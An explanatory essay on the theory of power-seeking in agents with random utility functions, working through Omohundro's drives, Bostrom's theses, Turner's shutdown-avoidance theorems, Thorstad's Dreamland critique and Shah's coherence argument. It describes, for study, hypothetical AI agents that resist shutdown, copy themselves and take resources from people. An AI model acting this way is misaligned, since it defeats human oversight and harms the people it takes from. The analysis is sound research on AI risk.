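# Is a random utility function dangerous in an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment?

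## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Some researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) think a machine could ruin the world even if nobody built it to be malicious. In their view, almost any goal would lead to this if the machine were good enough at pursuing it. One way to examine the idea is to choose the goal at random. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that sees through cameras and moves by controlling its joints. Its goal is set by a neural network, a program full of adjustable numbers, which turns camera images into scores. The network is untrained and its numbers are random, so the scores have no connection with anything people care about. The robot is superintelligent. It knows what each of its actions will cause, and it acts to get the highest score available.

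Marklund and colleagues expect that robot to work towards scenes that "may look nothing like the world as we know it", and they think rearranging the world this way would probably be catastrophic. They compare it with a robot whose behaviour, rather than its goal, comes from an untrained network. The second robot moves at random, so it falls over and lies there, lacking the skill to do serious damage.

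The example is informal and open to dispute. A network that scores camera images will give the same score to a real scene and to a good picture of it in front of the lens, so the robot might only need to print a picture. But a robot that aims to keep its score high has some reason to guard the picture. Settling the dispute requires more exact terms.

### Utility functions and policies

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and a higher number means that the agent prefers the outcome more. An outcome can be a whole course of events, not just how things stand on the last day. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Because the world involves chance, a policy seldom guarantees a single outcome; it makes some outcomes likely and others unlikely. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average utility of the outcomes it may lead to,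 with each outcome weighted by its probability. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected utility in the true environment:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $o$ is an outcome, $P(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability of that outcome if the agent follows that policy, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's utility. The "arg max" is the policy that makes the sum largest. Suppose three outcomes are randomly assigned utilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. One policy leads to the 0.4 outcome for certain. Another gives an equal chance of the 0.9 and 0.2 outcomes, for an expected utility of 0.55. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the second policy.

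Much of the mathematics uses a more specific model, the *Markov decision process*, in which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved their theorems about power-seeking. The agent chooses an action in each state of the environment, and the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent's goal is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state. The agent adds these numbers up over time, usually giving later ones less weight. Every reward function therefore yields a utility function over whole histories, but many utility functions cannot be written this way. For example, no fixed set of scores for rooms can express the goal "visit every room exactly once".

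### What makes a utility function random?

A lottery over goals needs rules, and different writers have used different ones. A much more specific version than the robot's untrained network comes from Arbital, an online reference work whose entries on AI alignment now sit on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field. On the definition in Arbital's *Random utility function*, one first writes each candidate utility function as a computer program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number. One then draws a program at random, with short programs much likelier than long ones. In the standard version, a utility function $U$ has the weight

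$$2^{-K(U)}$$

where $K(U)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $U$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. A utility function that needs 110 bits is about a thousand times less likely to come up than one that needs 100.

Arbital's definition leaves open how to handle programs that never finish running, whether to stop a few trivial programs from taking nearly all the probability, and whether to exclude goals that no physically possible agent could work towards. These choices affect what a typical randomly drawn utility function looks like.

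Arbital explicitly excludes utility functions that assign each outcome an independent random number between 0 and 1, on the ground that nobody could optimise one even if paid to. A world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has $2^{300}$ possible outcomes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Because the utilities are independent, knowing one outcome's utility doesn't help predict another's, so the agent can only check them all. Stuart Armstrong makes a similar exception in *General purpose intelligence* for an agent that needs five years each time it checks its goal, because it will not get much done.

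Formal work often uses the independent lottery anyway, or something close to it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, requires the lottery to be symmetric, meaning that shuffling the utilities among the outcomes leaves the probability unchanged. Independent draws satisfy this condition. Arbital's lottery does not, because it favours goals with short descriptions, and shuffling the utilities of such a goal usually makes its description longer. A theorem about symmetric lotteries therefore does not automatically hold for Arbital's. Tarsney's set of outcomes is finite and may be small, so the problem of endless search need not arise. Marklund and colleagues use a weaker condition than either, requiring only that the random goal carry no information about the environment or about what the designer wants.

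### What perfect knowledge leaves out

An agent has *perfect knowledge* if it knows the true probability of every outcome of every course of action it could take. An agent has *limited knowledge* if it must act on an incomplete or partly wrong model of its environment. Perfect knowledge is an enormous assumption, but it does not include knowing which outcome will occur. The agent that tossed the coin knew that the coin was fair but not how it would land, and half the time it would end up with 0.2, which is worse than the safe option it turned down.

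Knowledge does not include the computation needed to use it. A child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and those rules determine the best moves in every position, but the child still won't play perfectly. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a more extreme example, an agent whose goal is to make the SHA512 hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard procedure that scrambles any input into 512 bits with no visible pattern, so the agent could know all of physics and still have no idea how to pursue its goal.

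Models of the dangerous agent usually assume that this difficulty doesn't exist. Marklund and colleagues define the agent's policy as the one that maximises its utility function in the true environment, which gives the agent both perfect knowledge and unlimited computation.

They also assume, as most versions of the claim do, that the agent maximises *exactly*. This matters because the best option for a goal can be very different from the good options that come to mind. In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky describes a 2009 proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses. Schmidhuber expected such a machine to do science and make art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky replied that it would do better to build a device that encrypts long regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. This is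 pointless, but it raises the score more than science or art does. An agent that settled for a decent score might have stopped at science. Yudkowsky calls this restraint mild optimisation, and he warns that it is inadequate on its own, because a policy with a decent score may still be bad for people.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The idea predates its formulation in terms of random utility functions. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out to show that AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

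Omohundro told a conference in Memphis in March 2008 that, unless its designers take great care, a chess-playing robot will resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He chose the example because it sounds so innocent. He said the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", according to the transcript (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

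The argument starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Such a system has a reason to improve its own software, since the benefits would last for ever. But a change that garbled the goal would also last for ever, so the system has a reason to write its goal down clearly. Omohundro thinks the goal will end up as a utility function, citing a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling between them and gain nothing. Once the system has a utility function, the remaining drives follow. The system will guard the function against tampering, except in unusual cases (it might, for instance, adopt a taste for revenge to deter enemies). It will protect itself, because a robot that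 has been taken apart can't play chess. And it will gather space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal.

Omohundro (2016) later summarized the point about survival in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, arguing that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play while it is off.

The argument also requires that a strategy be better than the alternatives, not just helpful. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a traveller who wants to fly to San Francisco. Buying a ticket for $20,000 is better for the traveller than staying at home, but worse than buying one from another seller for $400. Similarly, to show that the chess robot will steal, one must show that no honest plan would yield as much chess. This is plausible if the robot wants as much chess as possible and faces no serious opposition, but much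 less plausible if its owners can easily catch it.

### Bostrom's two theses

Most people now know the argument in the form that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended two theses. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

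The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that attaining certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to be realized "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, resources and better technology.

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky defends a stronger form, in which an agent with a strange goal need not be defective in any way and faces no difficulty except working out how to achieve the goal. Arbital's lottery may leave out hopeless goals like the SHA512 one because the thesis implies only that competent agents are possible for tractable goals.

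Instrumental convergence makes strange goals look dangerous. In many situations, even an agent that cares only about the decimals of pi has a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. Bostrom thinks that even a modest goal might not prevent this. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them repeatedly, and gather more resources for further counts. If counting has no downside for the agent and no other action has higher expected utility, an exact maximiser never stops. But this argument only works if the agent has some remaining doubt, because an agent already certain of its 32 paperclips would gain nothing by counting them again. Bostrom also concedes that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily acquire resources, or that compete with others of similar strength.

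Omohundro spoke of "almost all goals", but there are infinitely many possible goals, so "almost all" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to weigh them. Choosing a utility function at random from a specified distribution supplies those weights. Tarsney calls an instrumental goal convergent if a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue it. Arbital proposes taking all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, discarding those that make intractable utility functions, and calling a strategy convergent if the best policies for at least 90% of the rest seem to include it. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and because nobody has carried out the count, judging whether a strategy passes it rests on intuition.

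### Three steps

The claim that a random utility function is dangerous in an agent with perfect knowledge now comes apart into three:

1. The agent seeks power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. The outcome is a catastrophe for people.
3. Real AI systems resemble the model closely enough for its results to apply to them.

Each can be false even if the others are true. For example, a random draw might produce a utility function that is maximized when the agent switches itself off right away, and such an agent would not seek power. How often that happens depends on the distribution the function is drawn from and on the environment.

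An agent might also seek power and leave people no worse off. The natural standard of comparison is the *baseline value*, which is the expected value for people if nobody deploys the agent. Bostrom allows that an agent whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi might happen to do best by promoting human welfare, though he expects it to kill people as soon as doing so would yield more decimals. Tarsney describes several routes from power to catastrophe. Losing control to a machine might be catastrophic in itself. The machine might use its power to achieve a final goal that leaves no room for people, such as converting the solar system into paperclips. Or it might wipe people out so that they can never threaten its position. Catastrophe also does not require the agent to seek power as a separate aim, because the outcome with the highest random score may have no people in it. Arbital connects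 this last worry with the thesis that human value is complex.

Finally, we might learn little about the systems that companies build even if everything said about the model is true. Arbital says that claims about instrumental convergence describe the space of possible agents and do not forecast what any laboratory will produce. Its lottery also does not draw from the agents that actually exist. People often use a *counting argument* to move from possible agents to actual ones: most possible goals lead to some result, so the goal of an actual system probably leads there too. The orthogonality thesis does not support that inference, although loose wording can make it seem to. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes Armstrong for first claiming that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal, and then saying that high intelligence puts very little constraint on what goals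 an agent could have. Readers can easily take the second statement to mean that all goals are about equally likely.

Tarsney reconstructs a more careful argument connecting the model to real systems. It uses the premise that alignment, making sure that artificial agents want what we want them to want, is hard to do with confidence before an agent is deployed. If agents with most goals tend to seek power, and developers cannot be sure that they have trained this tendency out, then developers should not be extremely confident that a new agent lacks it. That conclusion is far weaker than "the agent will probably seek power", and Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the argument because he does not think it is clear that alignment will be hard.

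## Does a perfectly informed agent with a random utility function seek power?

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of $k+1$ states and will stay forever in the one it picks. In one of these states the agent is shut down, and in the other $k$ it is not. Each state has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The agent knows all the rewards and picks the state with the highest one.

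Nothing in this lottery marks shutdown out from the rest, so each of the $k+1$ states is equally likely to be the best. The agent therefore chooses shutdown with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

The chance that shutdown is the agent's best state is 25% with three other states and 1% with 99 others, whatever the shape of the distribution its utilities are drawn from. The agent usually avoids shutdown only because another state has higher utility.

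Small changes to how rewards are drawn can change this answer a lot. The figure of $1/(k+1)$ holds only if shutdown's reward is drawn in the same way as every other state's. Suppose instead that shutdown is always worth 0, while each other state is independently equally likely to be worth more or less than 0. Shutdown is then best only if all $k$ other states are negative, which has probability $2^{-k}$. That is 12.5% for three other states and practically zero for 99. If every other state has a negative reward, perhaps because running the machine is penalized, the agent always shuts down.

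### Why more options mean more power

Now let the rewards be uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $k$ rewards is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $x^k$, so the best reward is on average

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^k)\,dx = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

An agent with one end state to choose from gets an average utility of 0.5 over random goals. With two states it gets about 0.67, and with 99 it gets 0.99. In the theorems below, power means this average, which rises with the number of end states the agent can reach. The average also equals the probability that the agent avoids shutdown, because if the best alternative is worth 0.8, for example, a uniform draw for shutdown falls below it 80% of the time.

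The gains from extra options shrink quickly. Going from 99 end states to 198 raises the average best reward only from 0.990 to 0.995, so an agent might not pursue the extra options if that required even a small sacrifice. Under a distribution with rare but enormous rewards, more options would continue to bring substantial gains. We can count states to estimate which option is probably best, but not how much the agent would give up to get it.

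*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this sort of count from a single choice to whole Markov decision processes. In its main example, an agent at a junction can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down, and it can never return to the junction. The right room has two places where the agent can settle. The left room has one, plus a second place that the agent must leave one step after entering.

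To describe what an agent can do without mentioning its goal, Turner and colleagues use *visit distributions*. A visit distribution records how often the agent will be in each state if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, with later visits counting for less:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If $\gamma$ is one half, an agent that stays in one state forever makes $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$ discounted visits to it. An agent that alternates between two states makes $4/3$ discounted visits to the one it starts in and $2/3$ to the other. The value of the policy is the sum of each state's discounted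 visits times its reward.

Some of the visit distributions available from a state are never worth choosing. In the right room, for example, alternating between the two places can never beat settling in the better one. Turner and colleagues leave such options out of their comparisons.

Their formula for power averages the value of the best item on the menu over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

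$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of reward functions, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent with reward function $R$ can get from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the total bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

With uniform rewards, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and either place in the right room has 2/3, the same as the averages for one and two options. The place in the left room where the agent can settle has a power between these. For a very patient agent it is 7/12, because if the other place in that room is better, the agent can only be there every second step.

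### What "most reward functions" means

A state's power depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions. If every reward function in $\mathcal{D}$ gives reward only for being shut down, then shutdown is the most powerful state, so no theorem could show that shutdown has little power under every distribution.

Turner and colleagues get around this by taking any reward function, or any distribution of reward functions, and considering every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, whatever the starting point, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the first option as favour the second. They compare this to a vote.

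There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 1 to shutdown and three other end states. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, which is 25% again. This time the figure doesn't depend on a probability distribution, since it would be the same for any four different numbers.

An option that wins under most rearrangements of the rewards may not win under the original rewards. If a developer gives an agent a reward function that favours shutdown, the agent will shut down, however many rearrangements would have made it do something else. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that weighting all the rearrangements equally is a choice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. There is a separate dispute about how much we can learn about actual agents from the rearrangements.

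### Two theorems about keeping options open

One of the two main theorems compares two actions, such as going left and going right at the junction. Suppose swapping pairs of states can turn everything the agent could do after going left into something it could do after going right. Suppose also that the agent can reach each room's states only by choosing that room at the junction. Then, at every discount rate, going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as going left. Going right also leads to at least as much power for most reward functions. If the right room offers something extra that could be uniquely best, neither result holds with left and right swapped.

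The proof works by swapping rewards between left and right. If a reward function gives 1 for each place in the left room and 0 elsewhere, the agent goes left. Swapping those rewards with the rewards of the matching places on the right makes the agent go right. Every reward function that makes the agent go left has its own counterpart that makes it go right, so those that make it go left can never be in the majority.

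Keeping options open can be benign. Turner and colleagues apply the same theorem to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase, and conclude that optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. But the robot may still break it later. If half of the possible final arrangements of the room include a broken vase, and their rewards are independent, there is a 50% chance that the arrangement with the highest reward includes a broken vase.

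The theorem's matching condition is hard to satisfy because the two menus must correspond step by step. The other theorem is easier to apply, but it only covers agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future. For such an agent, $\gamma$ is in effect 1. The time it takes to get somewhere and the rewards along the way don't affect this average, so only the agent's long-run pattern of visits to states matters. Suppose one set of these patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns worth choosing. Then, for most reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern.

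It follows that these agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay for ever, as long as other such states are available. A robot that could idle at a given spot on the floor will probably settle elsewhere, though it may cross that spot on its way. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown entirely, because they can't pass through it on the way to another state. They give the example of a position in Pac-Man where the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going elsewhere. Most reward functions make it optimal to survive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

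*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), gives a stronger result than "at least as many", which allows an even split. In the junction example, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the rearrangements of every reward function. Shutdown is therefore the only optimal choice for at most 25% of them, the same figure as in the basic count. More end states lower this limit, and Turner suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once. The thesis also extends the results to many agents that do not choose optimally.

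Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness makes the proof's matching condition hard to satisfy. In Pac-Man, for example, immediate death leads to one frozen screen for certain. If the ghosts move at random, no way of surviving leads to any particular screen for certain, so relabelling the screens cannot turn one case into the other. The theorem then doesn't prove that the agent avoids death for most reward functions, though this may still be true.

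### Patience

In the basic count, every end state was one step away. If the good ones are further off, the discount rate matters. Suppose shutdown is available now and gives a reward of 0.6 per step, while the best alternative gives 0.9 per step but takes ten extra steps to reach, with no reward along the way. An agent with a discount rate of 0.95 values the alternative at $0.95^{10} \times 0.9 \approx 0.54$ per step and shuts down. With a discount rate of 0.97, it values the alternative at about 0.66 and stays on.

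An agent with $\gamma = 0$ looks only at the next state. With independent rewards, it is equally likely to prefer the left room or the right room, because it ignores what lies further inside. So a random goal makes an agent avoid shutdown only if the agent is also patient enough to care about the places it could reach by staying on.

### When seeking power is a mistake

The theorems are not true by definition, because an agent can sometimes do better by moving to a state with less power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent can go north to a state with a power of 3/4 or north-east to a state with a power of 2/3. Going north keeps three final states within reach, while going north-east reaches two of them sooner but rules out the third. Going north is therefore optimal only if the third final state is the best, which happens a third of the time when rewards are independent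 and uniform.

Turner gives a more lopsided example in his thesis. The state to the right has more power than the state above at every discount rate greater than 0. Yet for an impatient agent, with a discount rate of 0.12 and rewards drawn from a distribution weighted towards high values, going up is optimal with a probability of about 91%.

This can happen because the agent has perfect knowledge. It has one reward function and knows exactly where its best final state is, so spare options are useless to it unless chance might spoil its plan. Power is an average over many reward functions, and it matters to an observer who doesn't know which one the agent has. For that observer, the region with more end states is usually a good guess for where the agent will end up. But the agent goes there because its best final state is there, and it will give up power if that state is somewhere else.

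A boatman drifting down a river can stop at any of five landings but can't turn back. If he is patient and his preferences are random and independent, there is an 80% chance that he prefers one of the later landings to the first. So he will probably drift past the first, even though this leaves him with four options instead of five.

Turner's thesis shows that when an agent is perfectly patient ($\gamma = 1$), no action can raise its expected power. Its power already includes everything it could eventually reach, so the best it can do is avoid losing any. By this measure, a penniless agent that could certainly make a fortune and spend it as it liked already has the power that the fortune would bring. For a patient agent, the theorems are therefore about keeping what is already within reach, whereas seeking power ordinarily means getting something you don't have yet. Turner also compares power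 to money, since an agent may gather it at one point to spend it at the next.

### From shutdown to resources

The theorems therefore give a fairly strong result about shutdown and a much weaker one about taking things from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", and say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents will disempower others. They also note that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

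In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. In his view, a tendency to avoid shutdown mostly helps to explain why we could not easily stop an agent that was already trying to take over, not why it would try. Power in Turner's sense does not explain this either, because it means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to save the whales or drink green tea. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering everybody as necessary to prevent shutdown, but whether they would depends on the situation. An agent whose owners are always ready to switch it off has a reason to prevent them from doing so, but hiding a copy of itself might be enough.

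Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources directly in an earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to put Omohundro's largely philosophical argument about drives into mathematical form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015) as a study of strategies that tend to be useful for most possible ends. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent uses resources to change them. Even if the agent is completely indifferent to what happens in one region, it will strip that region of resources if doing so yields more than it uses up and the agent can use the surplus where it does care.

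Suppose an agent wants as many decimals of pi as possible and can compute a million of them with each unit of energy. It has 10 units. A forest in the next valley would yield 100 units and take 5 to clear. If the agent leaves the forest alone, it gets 10 million decimals. If it clears the forest, it gets 105 million. The problem is that nothing in its utility function counts against clearing the trees.

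In this example, the agent would leave the forest standing if the trees yielded only 3 units, because it would lose energy by felling them. It would also leave the forest alone if it wanted only the first five million decimals, because it would already have enough energy and, unlike Bostrom's paperclip agent, no remaining uncertainty to resolve. A neighbour who could defend the forest might also make felling it take too much energy.

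Random utility functions need not take this form. In the independent lottery, every complete state of the world has its own random number, so the agent cares about almost everything. Its favourite state includes particular contents for the valley, and the agent takes whatever resources it needs to produce that state. The amount might be very large or quite small. An agent that can always use more resources, as the pi agent can, must want something that increases with resources. The independent lottery seldom produces such a goal, but a lottery that favours short programs might do so quite often, since "as many as possible" is a short instruction.

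### Thorstad's Dreamland

Counting end states can also favour a harmless option. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in Turner's junction with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states in one step, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the theorem about keeping options open, entering Dreamland is then optimal for at least as many rearrangements as entering either room.

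The basic count gives the same answer. With $m$ harmless end states in Dreamland and $k$ end states elsewhere, all equally close and with independent rewards, the best state is in Dreamland with probability

$$\frac{m}{m+k}$$

Splitting the harmless option into more states can turn a probably dangerous agent into a probably safe one. With one harmless state and three others, the agent has a 25% chance of preferring the harmless one. With nine harmless states and the same three others, the chance that it prefers a harmless state rises to 75%, and with 297 it rises to 99%.

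Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers can easily fix the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all these sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this response, but it gives up the way of counting states that made shutdown look unlikely. If a huge network of harmless states should get no more weight than one shutdown state, he argues, then we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

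The first option is easier to accept than it looks. Under the independent lottery, the agent would go to Dreamland with probability $m/(m+k)$, but somebody would have to build Dreamland first, and a perfectly informed agent would know if nobody had. A real Dreamland would be a computer in the world. Suppose its memory has $m$ possible arrangements, and an agent that stays outside can control the same memory along with ten lamps. The lamps have $2^{10} = 1024$ arrangements, so the outside agent can produce $1024m$ final states and the agent in Dreamland only $m$. The probability that Dreamland contains the best state is then 1 in 1025. A bigger memory doesn't change this, because it increases both numbers of states by the same factor. The world contains Dreamland and much else, so if we count the physical states an agent can bring about, the best one will normally be more likely to lie outside.

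Dreamland also has to be secure. Thorstad's model includes nobody who could cut off its power supply. If somebody could, an agent that expected to spend centuries there would have a reason to prevent this before entering, much as the robot had a reason to guard its printed picture.

We can also answer the other half of the dilemma. Even if the sheep-counting states are much the same, we can go on counting, provided that we count the features a utility function responds to instead of bare states. Turner's thesis does this for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects items, using reward functions that depend only on what the agent is carrying at the end. Of the four kinds of item the agent can end up with, only one is available if it stays in the first room, and it can get any of the other three by leaving. For any set of values placed on the items,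 at least three times as many rearrangements of those values favour leaving as favour staying. The number of positions the agent could stand in within the first room doesn't affect this ratio.

The same method removes most of Dreamland's advantage. If utility depends on how many sheep the agent counts, then a thousand slightly different ways of counting them add nothing, and an agent outside Dreamland could count more sheep by using more computers. The outside world offers every feature of Dreamland except being in Dreamland, and many that Dreamland lacks.

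I think this is the best reply to Thorstad, but it requires us to say which features of the world a random utility function depends on, whereas the shuffling theorems seemed to need no assumptions about what agents care about. If the function depends on thousands of features that an agent can produce only while it is running, shutdown will rarely be best. If it depends only on whether the agent is on or off, the agent will switch itself off half of the time. A utility function over whole histories would change the count again.

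## Does the answer depend on what the utility function is about?

In a simple example, a machine controls one lamp. It first chooses whether to keep running or shut down. If it keeps running, it makes nine more choices, each setting the lamp on or off. If it shuts down, its connection to the lamp breaks and a warning light comes on and stays on. The machine has perfect knowledge of this setup, and we draw its utility function at random.

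Suppose the utility function depends on what a camera in the room records from start to finish. If the machine lives, it can produce $2^9 = 512$ different recordings. If it dies, it gets only the recording of the warning light. Give each recording an independent random number, and the chance that the machine does best by dying is

$$\frac{1}{2^9+1} = \frac{1}{513}$$

or about 0.2%.

If utility depends only on how the room looks at the end, there are three possibilities: lamp on, lamp off and warning light. Dying is then best with probability 1/3.

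Finally, suppose that utility depends on the machine's own commands as well as on the recording. After the connection breaks, its program keeps issuing "on" and "off" commands that no longer do anything. With those commands included, there are 512 histories in which the machine dies and 512 in which it lives, so the chance that it dies in the best one is exactly 1/2.

| What utility depends on | Outcomes if it dies | Outcomes if it lives | Chance that dying is best |
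|---|---|---|---|
| The room at the end | 1 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| Everything the camera records | 1 | 512 | 1 in 513 |
| The recording and the machine's commands | 512 | 512 | 1 in 2 |

The machine and the room are the same in all three rows. So the claim that "most utility functions" favour survival has no definite meaning until we specify what the functions assign utility to.

We also have to say how likely each outcome is to be the machine's favourite. If we choose its favourite among the 513 camera recordings by first tossing a coin between living and dying, and then picking a recording from the group the coin selects, dying is now best half the time, even though the list of recordings is the same.

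### Turner's pixels

Turner worked through a much larger example of the same kind. An agent looks at a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it dies, and its later actions don't affect what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it can still produce $10{,}000^{49} = 10^{196}$ different sequences of images. For any utility function over these sequences, the rearrangements that favour living outnumber those that favour dying by at least $10^{196}$ to 1, apart from ties.

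The result also applies to milder losses of control. If the first action leaves the agent alive but able to flip only two pixels from then on, it has $2^{49}$ sequences left. The ratio in favour of keeping full control is still about $10^{181}$ to 1.

These ratios are so large because the utility function can treat every moment of the history separately. With a four-pixel image, the agent has about $10^{29}$ sequences to choose from if it lives. But there are only 16 possible final images, so if it cares only about the final image, the ratio is at most 16 to 1. This is why the theorems for rewards attached to states gave much smaller ratios. Turner suggested that a random utility function over observations might be far more dangerous in AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, than a random reward function in an optimal reinforcement learner. The ratios support this if "dangerous"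 means unlikely to accept shutdown, but they don't measure how the agent's favourite sequence of images would affect anybody else.

When the utility function also depends on actions, the bias disappears. The two sets of histories are equal in size, so the swapping argument works equally well in both directions. The same holds for any other pair of first actions. Turner concluded that the behaviour of an agent with such a utility function will tend to look like "random twitching", because the agent is carrying out its favourite sequence of commands and an observer will find no pattern in them.

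### Should a dead machine's commands count?

Counting 512 options for a dead machine is odd. The lamp example does so because the machine is only disconnected and its program keeps issuing commands. If dying stops the program, dying again leads to only one history, and the chance of dying goes back to 1 in 513. The even split therefore depends on the decision to count different commands issued after disconnection as different histories.

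Suppose the room contains a logbook that records every command, including those that have no effect. The final state of the room now includes the logbook, so the comparison for a utility function over final states becomes 512 against 512. Adding a logbook hardly seems like a change that should make a dangerous machine safe. It matters here only because drawing each state's utility independently treats two rooms that differ by one line in the logbook as no more alike than a room with people in it and a room on fire.

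Suppose instead that the machine's utility is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1, one depending on the camera recording and the other on the full list of commands. A machine that dies can still choose the highest-scoring commands, but it cannot change the number assigned to the warning light. A machine that lives can look for a history that scores well on both. Dying is now best only about 5% of the time, even though commands matter as much as the recording. For dying and living to be best equally often, utility must depend on the commands, and the value of what happens in the room must also change completely whenever the commands change.

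### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, used utility functions over histories to attack a popular argument for expecting dangerous AI. People who make this argument start from *coherence arguments*, such as the one about exploitable agents that Omohundro took from economics, and infer that a superintelligent machine will maximise expected utility and pursue some goal at our expense.

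Shah's reply is that every possible machine already maximises some utility function. Take any policy $\pi$ and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in history } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A machine that follows $\pi$ always gets 1, which is the most it can get. (Shah's own version awards a point at each step. Scoring the whole history closes a loophole, since a machine might otherwise disobey once to avoid shutdown and collect more points later.)

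If we know only that a machine maximises some utility function over histories, we know nothing about what it will do. Suppose a robot's motors are connected to a random number generator, and it twitches until something breaks. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 only to those exact twitches followed by that exact breakdown. Similarly, the traveller who keeps going from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back maximises a utility function that ranks that history of round trips highest.

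Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, so he did not conclude that AI is safe. He also thought a machine with an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that somebody can write down has to be fairly simple. He argued that the case for danger has to rest on facts about the machines people build, not on the mathematics of rational choice.

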